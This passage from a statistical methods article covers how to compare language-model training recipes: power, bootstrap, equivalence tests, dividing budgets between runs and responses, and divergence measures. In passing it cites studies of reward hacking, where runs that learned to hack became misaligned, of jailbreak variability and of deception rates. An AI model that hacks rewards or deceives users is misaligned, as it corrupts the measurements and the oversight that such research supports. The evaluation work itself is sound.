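In the refusal study of 150 models, three models per recipe would detect a 3.5-point difference between two particular recipes only about one time in eight, given the variation between models that Chang and colleagues measured. By the formula above, 80% power would take 16 models per recipe.

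Welch's test gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5% when runs were skewed, and somewhat more than 5% when there were fewer than ten runs and they fell into two clusters. Rank tests, often recommended for non-normal data, did worse when only one of the two distributions was skewed, and adding runs increased their error. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, though this reduces power considerably with five runs per condition.

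The bootstrap draws runs at random from the observed ones, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the average varies. A small number of observed runs may poorly represent all the runs that a recipe could produce. For three runs, the usual 95% bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If runs are spread symmetrically around their mean, that interval contains the mean only 75% of the time. With five runs, the figure is about 85%. Jose and Stastny's run-level intervals are therefore probably also too narrow, though they reflect the uncertainty much better than the pooled ones.

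Advice conflicts on how many runs the bootstrap needs. The 2019 guide says never to use it with fewer than 50, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that it works well from about 10. But the 2021 study used 26 Atari games with separate training runs for each, so "10 runs" meant 260 trained agents, and it resampled runs within each game. A language model answers every prompt in a suite with the same weights, so more prompts don't add runs. The stricter advice therefore fits dispositions better.

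Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests altogether, because a yes-or-no verdict hides the size of an effect and readers mistake "not significant" for "no difference". They recommend publishing intervals and the result of every run. With five runs, few summaries are more useful than a list of all five results.

The 2019 guide also warns against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but this seems to reflect its implementation of the test. In its table, the test detects a small difference 30% of the time with two runs per algorithm, but an exact test on four runs can't produce a p-value below 0.33, so it can never reject at the 5% level. With any number of runs, an exact test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, provided that recipes with equal averages also have the same distribution of results. It can mislead when the averages are equal but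 one recipe's runs are much more scattered, especially if the groups are unequal in size.

All these tests treat the prompts as fixed. Sellam and colleagues, who pretrained BERT 25 times, developed the multi-bootstrap for claims that should extend to both new runs and new prompts. Each repetition draws a random set of runs and, separately, a random set of prompts, then recalculates the difference. If several fine-tuned models share a pretraining run, the method averages over them and resamples the pretraining runs rather than the individual models. If each treated model has an untreated partner from the same pretraining run, the method draws the two together, so the variation they share cancels out.

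They used it to ask whether training BERT from scratch on gender-balanced text reduces bias more than adding such text at the end. The difference in the bias correlation was about −0.06 to −0.07 however they calculated it, but its p-value was not stable:

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Test items (60 occupations) only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

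Resampling only the runs would have suggested a clear effect. The study had enough runs, with 25 per condition, but too few occupations, with 60. Most studies of dispositions have too few runs instead, and the multi-bootstrap doesn't fix that. Its mathematical guarantee holds as the numbers of runs and items both grow, and with three runs its intervals are too narrow for the same reason as any other bootstrap's.

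A mixed model handles uneven designs better than a t-test on run averages. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how much data a model needs to regain a skill that developers withheld from its training. Their 312 training runs branched off from only 27 source runs, and branches of one source resemble each other, so they gave each source run its own random intercept. When every condition has the same number of runs and every run has the same number of responses, the two methods give nearly the same answer, so using a mixed model doesn't remove the need for more runs.

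With few runs, the model also sometimes estimates the between-run variance as exactly zero. It then treats all responses as independent, which is the error it was supposed to prevent, and this is easy to miss. In the 2.6% example, with three runs per condition and only 100 responses per run, the estimate would be zero about 37% of the time.

Sometimes it is better not to calculate a p-value. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods that train a model on its own answers. Under one method, accuracy rose by 4.0 points with the first seed but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the next two. The first seed had been tested on more problems, so the researchers rescored it on the 175 problems used for the other two, but the results still conflicted. They report the spread across the three seeds instead of pooling them into one p-value.

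### Estimating the spread itself

Measuring how widely runs differ takes more runs than comparing two averages. If measured rates are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for their standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate, is:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Showing that one recipe is less consistent than another is even harder. With five runs of each, the measured standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of 3.1 for the difference to be significant.

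This imprecision also makes it hard to plan the number of runs, which depends on the square of the standard deviation. A five-run pilot that gives an estimate of 26 runs per condition is compatible with a true requirement of anywhere from about 9 to 210. Colas and colleagues describe a case in which an unlucky but not unusual five-run pilot would lead researchers to plan 7 runs when they need 17. They advise at least 20 runs in a pilot, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about 10. For large models, either pilot would cost more than most whole studies.

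The speech study estimated its spread from six runs, so it describes its seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude and explains the 94 as meaning "more than anyone will train". In the same study, one measure needed five seeds with 460 hours of training audio but only one with 960 hours. A spread borrowed from a different setup may therefore be badly wrong.

A remedy that takes less compute is to pool the variation from many conditions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of training choices in small language models, with five runs of one configuration and two of each of 15 others. Two runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but all 35 together estimate it as precisely as 20 runs of one configuration would. The pooled estimate was 0.0036 units of prediction error. An indirect method had given 0.0102. That method needs only one run per configuration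 because it assumes that most of the training choices have no effect.

Pooling assumes that every configuration has the same spread, and two seeds per configuration are too few to confirm this, as the study acknowledges. The assumption is less plausible for dispositions, since a recipe with a 1% rate has less room to vary than one with a 30% rate. Working in log-odds helps, but the assumption still fails when the pool mixes stable recipes with ones whose runs fall into clusters.

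### Rare bad runs

An average and a standard deviation can both miss the outcome that matters most to a developer, an occasional run that goes badly wrong. If this happens in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is 27% with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Reaching 95% takes 29 runs, just as it takes 29 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 10% of responses. Ten good runs in a row show only that the share of bad runs is probably below 26%.

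Most laboratories cannot train enough models to compare recipes by their share of bad runs. Each run gives only one yes-or-no result, so distinguishing a 10% share from a 20% share takes about 200 runs per condition, however many responses each model gives.

Jose and Stastny's training curves suggest a more practical approach of separating runs by what happened in them. They plot misalignment separately for runs that learned to hack and runs that did not, and it rose only in the first group. That ties misalignment to an event researchers can watch for during training. But comparing only the runs that hacked leaves out how often hacking starts, and document training also made hacking quicker and more reliable. A developer choosing between training recipes needs to know both how often runs learn to hack and how misaligned those runs become.

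### Showing that runs agree

Researchers often report that seeds "gave similar results" because a test found no significant difference. With three runs per condition, that is very weak evidence of similarity. In the 2.6% example, the test would miss a doubling of the rate more than half the time.

An equivalence test requires evidence of agreement before researchers can claim that two conditions agree. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference above the margin and one to rule out a true difference below the negative of the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

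With three runs of each recipe in the example, that interval would typically extend 2.2 points in each direction. Even if the recipes were identical, the researchers could not show that their rates agreed to within 2 points, a margin nearly as large as the 2.6% rate itself. To show agreement to within 1 point with 80% power, they would need about 28 runs of each recipe. Showing this for two particular models is much easier. If their true rates are equal, it takes about 4,300 responses from each.

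Claiming that runs of one recipe agree with each other requires an upper limit on the between-run standard deviation. If five runs with 1,000 responses each differ by no more than sampling noise would predict, the 95% upper limit is still about 1.1 points, so a sixth run might not match them. That limit is nearly as large as the standard deviation that produced the 44% false-alarm rate above.

### Many behaviors and choices made in advance

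A safety evaluation usually covers several behaviors, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten independent behaviors and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which both guides by Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten behaviors, a p-value must then be below 0.005 to count as significant, which a permutation test cannot reach with five runs per condition. The correction also raises the 15.7 in the power formula to 26.6, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 44 runs instead of 26.

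Jose and Stastny avoided this by averaging their ten measures into a single score before testing. They add that the document-trained runs scored higher on all ten, but this is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations because the same nine models produced every measure. Opposite changes can also cancel out in a combined score. Researchers who want to test each behavior separately can instead take every relabeling of the runs, record the largest standardized difference across all the behaviors, and compare each real difference with that list. This loses less power than Bonferroni when behaviors rise and fall together.

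A small number of runs also makes it easy to get a significant result through choices that seem harmless at the time. Researchers who test after five runs per condition, then train five more and test again if the first result isn't significant, raise their false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. Picking the checkpoint after seeing the scores has a similar effect, as does dropping a run that "failed", which may have been the rare bad run the study needed to find. Preregistration means writing down, before training, the number of runs, the main behavior, the checkpoint, the test and the grounds for excluding a run.

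Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting its result, before running the experiment that tested it. Their appendices mark which findings they had not registered. These exploratory findings include the figures for jailbreak templates with a 10- to 20-point lead, because the researchers decided to group the leads by size after seeing the data.

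## How should a fixed budget be divided between runs and responses?

Researchers with a fixed budget can pay for another training run only by collecting fewer judged responses. The best division depends on the cost of a run relative to that of a response, and on the variance of single responses relative to the variance between runs.

### The allocation formula

Suppose researchers train *k* runs and collect *n* responses from each. The total cost is *k*(*c*₁ + *nc*₂), where *c*₁ is the cost of a run and *c*₂ the cost of generating and judging one response. The variance of the recipe's mean rate is (*B* + *W*/*n*)/*k*, where *B* is the between-run variance and *W* the variance of a single response. Multiplying the two removes *k*:

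cost × variance = (*B* + *W*/*n*)(*c*₁ + *nc*₂)

With the budget fixed, the best *n* is the one that makes this product smallest. Only two terms of the expanded product depend on *n*: *Bc*₂*n*, which grows with it, and *Wc*₁/*n*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*n* = √(*c*₁/*c*₂ × *W*/*B*)

The formula is standard in survey sampling. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) takes it from a 1977 textbook by Cochran and uses it to decide how many programs an AI should write to test a research idea and how many seeds to run each program with.

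Suppose a fine-tuning run costs $200 and a judged response costs $0.01. In the earlier example with a mean rate of 2.6%, *W* is 0.0253 and *B* is 0.000137. The cost ratio is 20,000 and the variance ratio about 185, so the best number is about 1,900 responses per run, which cost $19. With $2,200 to spend, the options compare as follows:

| Responses per run | Runs | Standard error of the recipe's mean (points) |
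|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 1,900 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 24,000 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 1.17 |

The exact number of responses matters little. Halving or doubling 1,900 raises the variance by only about 4% for the same budget. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 8,400 units with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three, and 12,180 with one.

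At the best split, the share of the budget spent on responses equals the share of the variance that comes from sampling them (both are about 9% here). Researchers can use this to quickly check an existing design. For example, if responses take 2% of the budget but sampling them causes half the variance, researchers should buy more responses.

The split also works well when *B* is poorly estimated. The five runs in the example are compatible with a between-run standard deviation anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 points, and the best number of responses per run falls from about 3,700 to 600 over that range. At either extreme, 1,900 responses per run would give a variance only 4% to 6% above the minimum. The total budget needed is far more sensitive to *B*, because the number of runs needed is nearly proportional to it. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* recommends planning with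 the largest plausible variances, so that the study has enough power even in the worst case. This also keeps the formula from putting the whole budget into one run when a pilot estimate of *B* is zero.

The formula treats responses as independent, but all the runs usually answer the same prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, deals with the same problem by separating four variances: between training seeds, between maps, the interaction of seed and map, and noise between repeated evaluations. With prompts in place of maps, the variance of a mean over *s* runs, *N* prompts and *m* responses per prompt is

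σ²(run)/*s* + σ²(prompt)/*N* + σ²(interaction)/(*sN*) + σ²(response)/(*sNm*)

Repeating prompts reduces only the last term, so the 1,900 responses should go to 1,900 different prompts unless new prompts take a lot of work to write. More runs don't reduce the prompt term, but that term cancels out when models trained with the two recipes answer the same prompts.

### When a run costs a million dollars

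The best number of responses per run grows with the square root of the cost of a run. At $1 million per run, it is about 136,000, which would cost $1,360, or 0.14% of the run's cost. Using only 10,000 would raise the variance by less than 2%. Researchers can therefore collect as many responses as they find useful, and the budget effectively determines only the number of runs. By the power formula, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 22 runs per condition even with unlimited responses, so the experiment would cost $44 million. Detecting the same difference with $200 runs would cost about $10,500.

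In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report replicates that used an amount of compute between these extremes. They pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for about 60 hours, or roughly 15,300 GPU-hours, and all ten took about 153,000.

The ten models had very similar scores on large capability benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about everyday situations, and 0.45 points on TriviaQA. It was larger on small benchmarks, at 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100 questions. None of the 13 benchmarks measured a disposition such as deception or refusal, so these figures can't be used as estimates of *B* for dispositions.

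The same experiment shows why it is a mistake to economize on evaluation. Madaan and colleagues tested a method that replaces a benchmark with 100 representative questions:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs, full benchmark (points) | With 100 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 |

Evaluating one model on all 13 full benchmarks took about 28 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the compute used to train it. Reducing evaluation compute further would save almost nothing overall and would hide most differences between recipes.

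If researchers can afford only one run, they can measure the resulting model's rate and per-prompt profile precisely and test whether it differs from another model. But they can't estimate *B*, because one run doesn't show how much runs vary. They can borrow a value from cheaper experiments, as long as they state it as an assumption. With the spread in the 2.6% example, a gap between two single models would have to exceed about 3 points to be evidence of a difference between their recipes.

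### Pretraining runs and post-training seeds

A chat model's training can vary in both pretraining and post-training. In the refusal study of 150 models, differences between pretraining runs accounted for 32% of the variance in average non-refusal rates and post-training seeds for 19%, with the rest due to data recipes. If each recipe has *a* pretraining runs and each run has *b* post-training seeds, the variance of a recipe's mean is 32/*a* + 19/(*ab*), as a percentage of that total variance.

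The precision you get from six finished models therefore depends on how many pretraining runs they come from. Six pretraining runs with one seed each give a variance of 8.5. Three runs with two seeds each give 32/3 + 19/6, or 13.8, and a single run with six seeds gives 35.2.

Counting finished models ignores the price of pretraining, however. Suppose that a pretraining run costs 100 times as much as a post-training run:

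| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds on each | Cost (post-training runs) | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 306 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 606 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 540 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 21 | 605 | 6.6 |

With a budget of 306 units, the best design is three pretraining runs with two seeds each. With about 600 units, the best design is five pretraining runs with 21 seeds each, though the first eight seeds per run provide most of the benefit. Six pretraining runs with one seed each is a poor use of about 600 units, because reducing post-training noise takes so little of the budget.

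The allocation formula applies at each level in turn, using the costs and variances of neighboring levels. Here it gives √(100 × 19/32), or about 8, post-training seeds per pretraining run. Because the variance shares are uncertain, the best number could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. If the budget covers only a few pretraining runs, rounding also matters, so it is better to list every whole-number design that fits the budget and pick the one with the lowest variance. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) does this for audits with three nested levels: templates, the programs generated from them, and edits to each program.

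*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which adding a new unit requires no extra resources. It tests coding agents on rewritten versions of a task and proves that, for a fixed number of attempts, every attempt should use a new version. Similarly, if new pretraining runs required no extra resources, every response should come from a new run.

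### Cheaper substitutes for replicates

Since full replicates are often unaffordable, researchers use several substitutes, each of which leaves out some of the variation:

| Substitute | What varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating only post-training | Post-training randomness | Differences between pretraining runs |
| Repeating the end of pretraining | The last batches of pretraining | Differences that arise earlier |
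| Comparing late checkpoints | Fluctuations near the end of one run | Lasting differences between runs |
| Training smaller models | The whole recipe on a smaller scale | Effects that depend on model size |
| Resampling one model's responses | The sampled responses | All variation between runs |

Repeating only post-training is enough when a developer has one base model and wants to choose a post-training recipe for it, but it is misleading for broader claims. Using the shares above, a researcher with six post-training seeds on one base model would calculate a variance of 19/6, or 3.2, for the recipe's mean. The true value is 35.2, so the reported standard error would be less than a third of what it should be. Repeating only post-training also makes findings about particular attacks look more consistent across runs than they are. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different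 Jailbreaks*, the most effective jailbreak template stayed the same in 67% of pairs under a new post-training seed, compared with 27% under a new pretraining run.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through pretraining and finished training it three times on separate sets of data. A full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so each repeat of the last 10% took roughly 150. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although individual tasks varied by up to 0.9. Gao and colleagues use this to argue that their single-run experiments have low variance, but all three models shared the first 90% of training.

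The end of pretraining can still affect dispositions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in their last 1% of tokens, yet refused differently after identical post-training. Those branches saw different data, so we can't infer how much variation would come from reshuffling the same final data.

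Late checkpoints require almost no extra compute, since developers often save them anyway. The best evidence for using them comes from Heineman and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between checkpoint noise and variation between runs in an experiment that took 23,000 GPU-hours of training. This correlation means that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tend to vary more between runs, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size.

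Checkpoints are therefore more useful for choosing evaluations and smoothing scores than for calculating error bars. Heineman and colleagues needed about 20 checkpoints to estimate the noise to within 20% on most benchmarks. When they averaged each model's score over its last few checkpoints, small models' scores correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a larger model 71.3% of the time, up from 68.9%, on the average of all 30 benchmarks.

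Researchers can repeat the whole recipe by using smaller models. Gao and colleagues needed 776 GPU-hours for a 600-million-parameter model and 3,085 for one with three billion parameters, so four small runs take about as much compute as one large run. But the results may change with model size. When Heineman and colleagues used 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models, they were right 93% of the time on an easy science test but only 46% of the time on GSM8K, a set of math problems that small models can barely solve. Similarly, if a model is too weak to find a flaw in a test, researchers can't use it to learn whether its recipe encourages cheating. The between-run variance may also change with size, so an estimate from small models is a rough guide at best.

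Resampling one model's responses, for example with a bootstrap, captures only sampling noise. In the 2.6% example with 10,000 responses, the resampled standard error would be about seven times too small for a claim about the recipe.

### Do shared seeds cancel noise?

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends pairing: training both conditions with the same seeds and comparing the results seed by seed. If the rates of paired runs have equal variances and a correlation *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1−*r*.

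The benefit of pairing therefore depends on *r*. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that shared seeds helped in an economic simulation, where they give both conditions the same initial state and random shocks. It notes that with little or no correlation, paired evaluation is no more precise than using independent runs.

Large language models seem to be closer to the second case. In the refusal study, the refusal profiles of models pretrained from the same seed were barely more alike than those of models pretrained from different seeds. Models trained with two different recipes would presumably have even less in common.

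Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They averaged the predictions of several models, which improves results only if the models make different errors. Changing just the data order or just the initial weights gave most of the benefit of changing both, so models that share one of these sources of randomness are still quite different.

Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With five runs per condition, a paired t-test has 4 instead of 8, which raises the threshold for significance by about 20%. The correlation between paired runs would have to exceed roughly 0.3 to make up for this. Using the same seeds in both conditions is harmless, but researchers should decide in advance whether to analyze the runs as pairs, and shouldn't assume that shared seeds have made a small study precise.

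Sharing a trained model is much more effective. If researchers apply two post-training recipes to the same base models, the differences between pretraining runs cancel out as long as they affect both recipes equally. Based on the shares above, this could remove up to 32/51, or 63%, of the variance. It would not remove variance that arises because one recipe works better on some base models than others, so a general claim still needs several base models.

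### Adding runs until a rule is met

In a sequential design, researchers decide the number of runs as they go. They train a first batch, test the result, and train more only if it is unclear. This can save half the budget or more when the difference is large, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Researchers can solve this by dividing the permitted error between the tests before training starts. For example, they could require *p* below 0.01 after five runs per condition and below 0.04 after ten. The chance of at least one false positive across the two tests is then at most 5%, the sum of the thresholds. A permutation test can meet the first threshold only if the two groups of five don't overlap at all, and testing after only three runs per condition would be pointless.

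Adding the two thresholds is slightly too strict because the tests share data. *AdaStop* (2023), a method for comparing reinforcement-learning agents, accounts for this overlap. At each test, it relabels the runs in every possible way within each batch and discards the relabelings that would already have ended the experiment. It then sets the new threshold from the rest, so the total false-positive rate stays at the chosen level.

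Like other permutation tests, this one can give misleading results if one recipe's runs vary more than the other's. Researchers can guard against this by dividing the difference in means by its standard error before relabeling. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) develops this approach for medical trials. In its simulations, the test controlled the false-positive rate well, including with batches as small as five.

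Researchers can also stop when the difference looks too small to matter. This can't increase false positives, because the experiment ends without claiming an effect, but it does reduce power. Stopping early for a large difference also usually leads to an overestimate of the effect, because experiments are more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated it.

Some studies instead add runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough. With only a few runs, sampling tends to stop when their results happen to be unusually close together, so the interval is narrower than the true uncertainty warrants. Requiring a minimum of about ten runs reduces the problem.

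Any of these rules fails if researchers can replace a disappointing run without reporting it. *Memory or a Clock?* guards against this by fixing the compared architectures, the training budget and the rule for generating all 30 seeds in a file written before training began. A sequential study can fix a list of seeds in the same way and take the next seed each time it adds a run.

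## When is a divergence between response distributions the right measure?

A rate measures one behavior that researchers have named in advance. Two models with the same rate can still differ in ways nobody thought to test, so researchers sometimes compare everything the models write. They can do this with a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here the distributions are *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*), the probabilities that the two models give response *y* to the same prompt.

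### Four divergences

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability over all responses:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. If a response is equally likely to come from either model, the best guess about which one wrote it is correct with probability ½ + TV/2.

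Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *P* to *Q*, KL(*P*‖*Q*), is the average strength of evidence that one response from *P* provides for *P* over *Q*. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Its value depends on which model comes first, and it is infinite if *P* can produce a response that *Q* cannot.

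Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with their average, *M* = (*P*+*Q*)/2:

JS = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

It is the average information that one response carries about which model wrote it, and it cannot exceed 1 bit.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel *k*, which scores how similar two responses are:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

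Here *y* and *y*′ are responses from one model, *z* and *z*′ are responses from the other, and E is an average over random draws. MMD is large when responses from the same model resemble each other more than responses from different models do. (Some texts call this quantity the squared MMD.)

### Token probabilities or samples?

Researchers can't estimate the first three divergences for full text by counting responses, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token responses. They need token probabilities, whose product is the probability of the whole response. They can then sample responses from *P* and average log *P*(*y*) − log *Q*(*y*), which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which averages over every possible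 next token at each step instead of using only the sampled one. This estimator is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

Many companies don't release these probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI gave users the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position and Anthropic gave none. MMD needs only samples, and the other three measures do too once researchers sort responses into a few categories, such as refusals and non-refusals.

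A plug-in estimate, which puts observed frequencies straight into the divergence formula, is biased upward when samples are small. Two identical models usually have different observed frequencies by chance, and these differences can only raise the estimate, so they don't cancel out. Suppose two identical models each choose evenly among 100 answers. With ten responses from each, the plug-in total variation averages about 0.91, although the true value is zero. For JS divergence between identical models, the bias is about (*K*−1)/(4*n*) nats with *n* responses per model and *K* well-filled categories. The usual MMD estimator avoids this bias by leaving out comparisons of a response with itself, so it averages zero for identical models and is sometimes negative.

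### How a rare behavior gets lost

Suppose one model deceives its user in 1% of responses and another in 0.1%. If we label each response only as deceptive or not, the total variation distance is 0.009, so the best guess about which model wrote a response is right 50.45% of the time. The KL divergence of the first model from the second is about 0.014 nats, and the JS divergence is about 0.002 nats. A tenfold difference in a serious behavior is small on all three measures, but it is still detectable because evidence from separate responses adds up. If both rates were known, about 210 responses from the first model would favor that model by 20 to 1 on average.

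When full text is compared, differences in style can be far larger than a difference in a behavior such as deception. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of responses from one and 13.9% from the other. This difference alone makes the total variation distance at least about 0.13. Making an extra 0.9% of responses deceptive could change that distance by at most 0.009.

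They also used KL divergence to find the tokens where the two versions' predictions differed most, then sampled continuations from each version at those points. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether an equation opened with one dollar sign or two.

Replicates differ by large amounts on this scale too. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL divergence from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 fixed texts. Typical values were:

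| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Seven seeds of one 410-million-parameter model | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Models of different types | 2.2 |

At 0.1 bits per byte, the difference between two seeds is about 100 bits over a 1,000-byte text. The tenfold difference in deception amounts to 0.02 bits per response. The first figure is thousands of times larger, though the comparison is loose because the texts came from a training corpus and not from the models' own responses. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, also moved models about as far as fine-tuning did. The size of a divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether developers have changed a model's dispositions.

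### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use MMD to check whether a company that serves an open model is really running the published weights. Their main test works as follows:

1. Collect responses from the published model and from the company's service. The experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten 50-token responses per prompt.
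2. Score the similarity of every two responses to the same prompt with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both have the same token. Responses to different prompts score zero.
3. Calculate the MMD by adding the average similarity within each sample and subtracting twice the average similarity between the samples.
4. Run a permutation test by repeatedly shuffling the labels that show where each response came from and recalculating the MMD.

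The median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. To get that figure, Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling in step 4 with many new pairs of samples from the published model. In a smaller check on two models, shuffling gave similar power.

Power varied widely around the median. With 8-bit quantization, it was 100% for Llama 3 70B but 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Cai and colleagues, who used shuffling, also found power below 20% for smaller models. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

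In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples with a low learning rate. After only 42 training steps, the test could tell the model from the original more than half the time, using Wikipedia prompts unrelated to code. That is good evidence that the model changed, but it doesn't show whether the model became more likely to deceive or cheat.

More sensitive tests widen this gap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the sampling temperature near zero, a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and changes the output. The method detects small changes from single tokens, at one-thirtieth the cost of earlier tests that use only text.

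For separately trained models, testing for exact equality is pointless. Two replicates have different weights and almost certainly different response distributions, so a sensitive enough test will reject equality. The size of the difference and what it consists of are what matter.

### The kernel decides what counts as a difference

| Kernel | When two responses count as similar | What can produce a large MMD |
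|---|---|---|
| Exact match | They are identical | Any change in the text |
| Hamming | They share tokens at the same positions | Changes in wording, layout or opening phrase |
| Embedding | A separate model gives them similar numerical summaries | Changes in meaning, and often in length or format |
| Behavior label | Both show the behavior | A change in the behavior's rate |

An exact-match kernel can in principle detect any difference, but long responses almost never repeat, so small samples usually contain no matches. Its power to detect a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B was 5%, against 93% for the Hamming kernel. However, the Hamming kernel misses any difference that doesn't change how often each token appears at each position. It can also exaggerate trivial changes, since one extra word at the start shifts every later token.

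Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare embeddings, so that two phrasings of the same medical advice count as nearly the same. They collect similarity scores within one set of responses and between two sets, then calculate the JS divergence, rather than MMD, between the two collections. They point out that a negative result means only that the embeddings showed no shift in meaning, not that the distributions are identical.

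If the only feature is a behavior label of 0 or 1, the MMD on a prompt is the squared difference between the two models' rates of that behavior, so it compares rates in less convenient units. For rates of 1% and 0.1%, for example, it is 0.009², or 0.000081.

Continuous scores keep more information than yes-or-no labels. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares the distributions of toxicity scores from two models and counts a shift only if it exceeds a chosen tolerance. In a comparison of recipes, the typical distance between replicates would be a natural tolerance.

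A divergence computed on response text is less closely tied to any particular outcome than one computed on behavior labels. Across pairs of services, the Hamming MMD explained only 39% of the variance in differences in coding accuracy. Some pairs produced very different text even though both services solved under 10% of the problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

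### The One-Word Census

Researchers can also keep style out of the comparison by asking for one-word answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. Exact matching works well on such short answers, so no judge or embedding is needed. In an earlier pilot with longer answers, wordiness and formatting made the model Ernie 4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content on an embedding measure. Its one-word answers were more conventional than most.

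Each answer gets a surprisal score based on how often all the other models gave it:

surprisal = −log₂[(count + 1)/(total answers + number of distinct answers)]

Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer no other model gave. Each extra bit means the other models were half as likely to give that answer. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4.

Apart from the adjustment for unseen answers, a model's average surprisal equals its KL divergence from the other models plus its own entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. A high score can therefore come from unusual preferences or just from variety. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits under normal sampling but 0.94 when it gave only its most likely answers, so most of its high score came from variety. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese.

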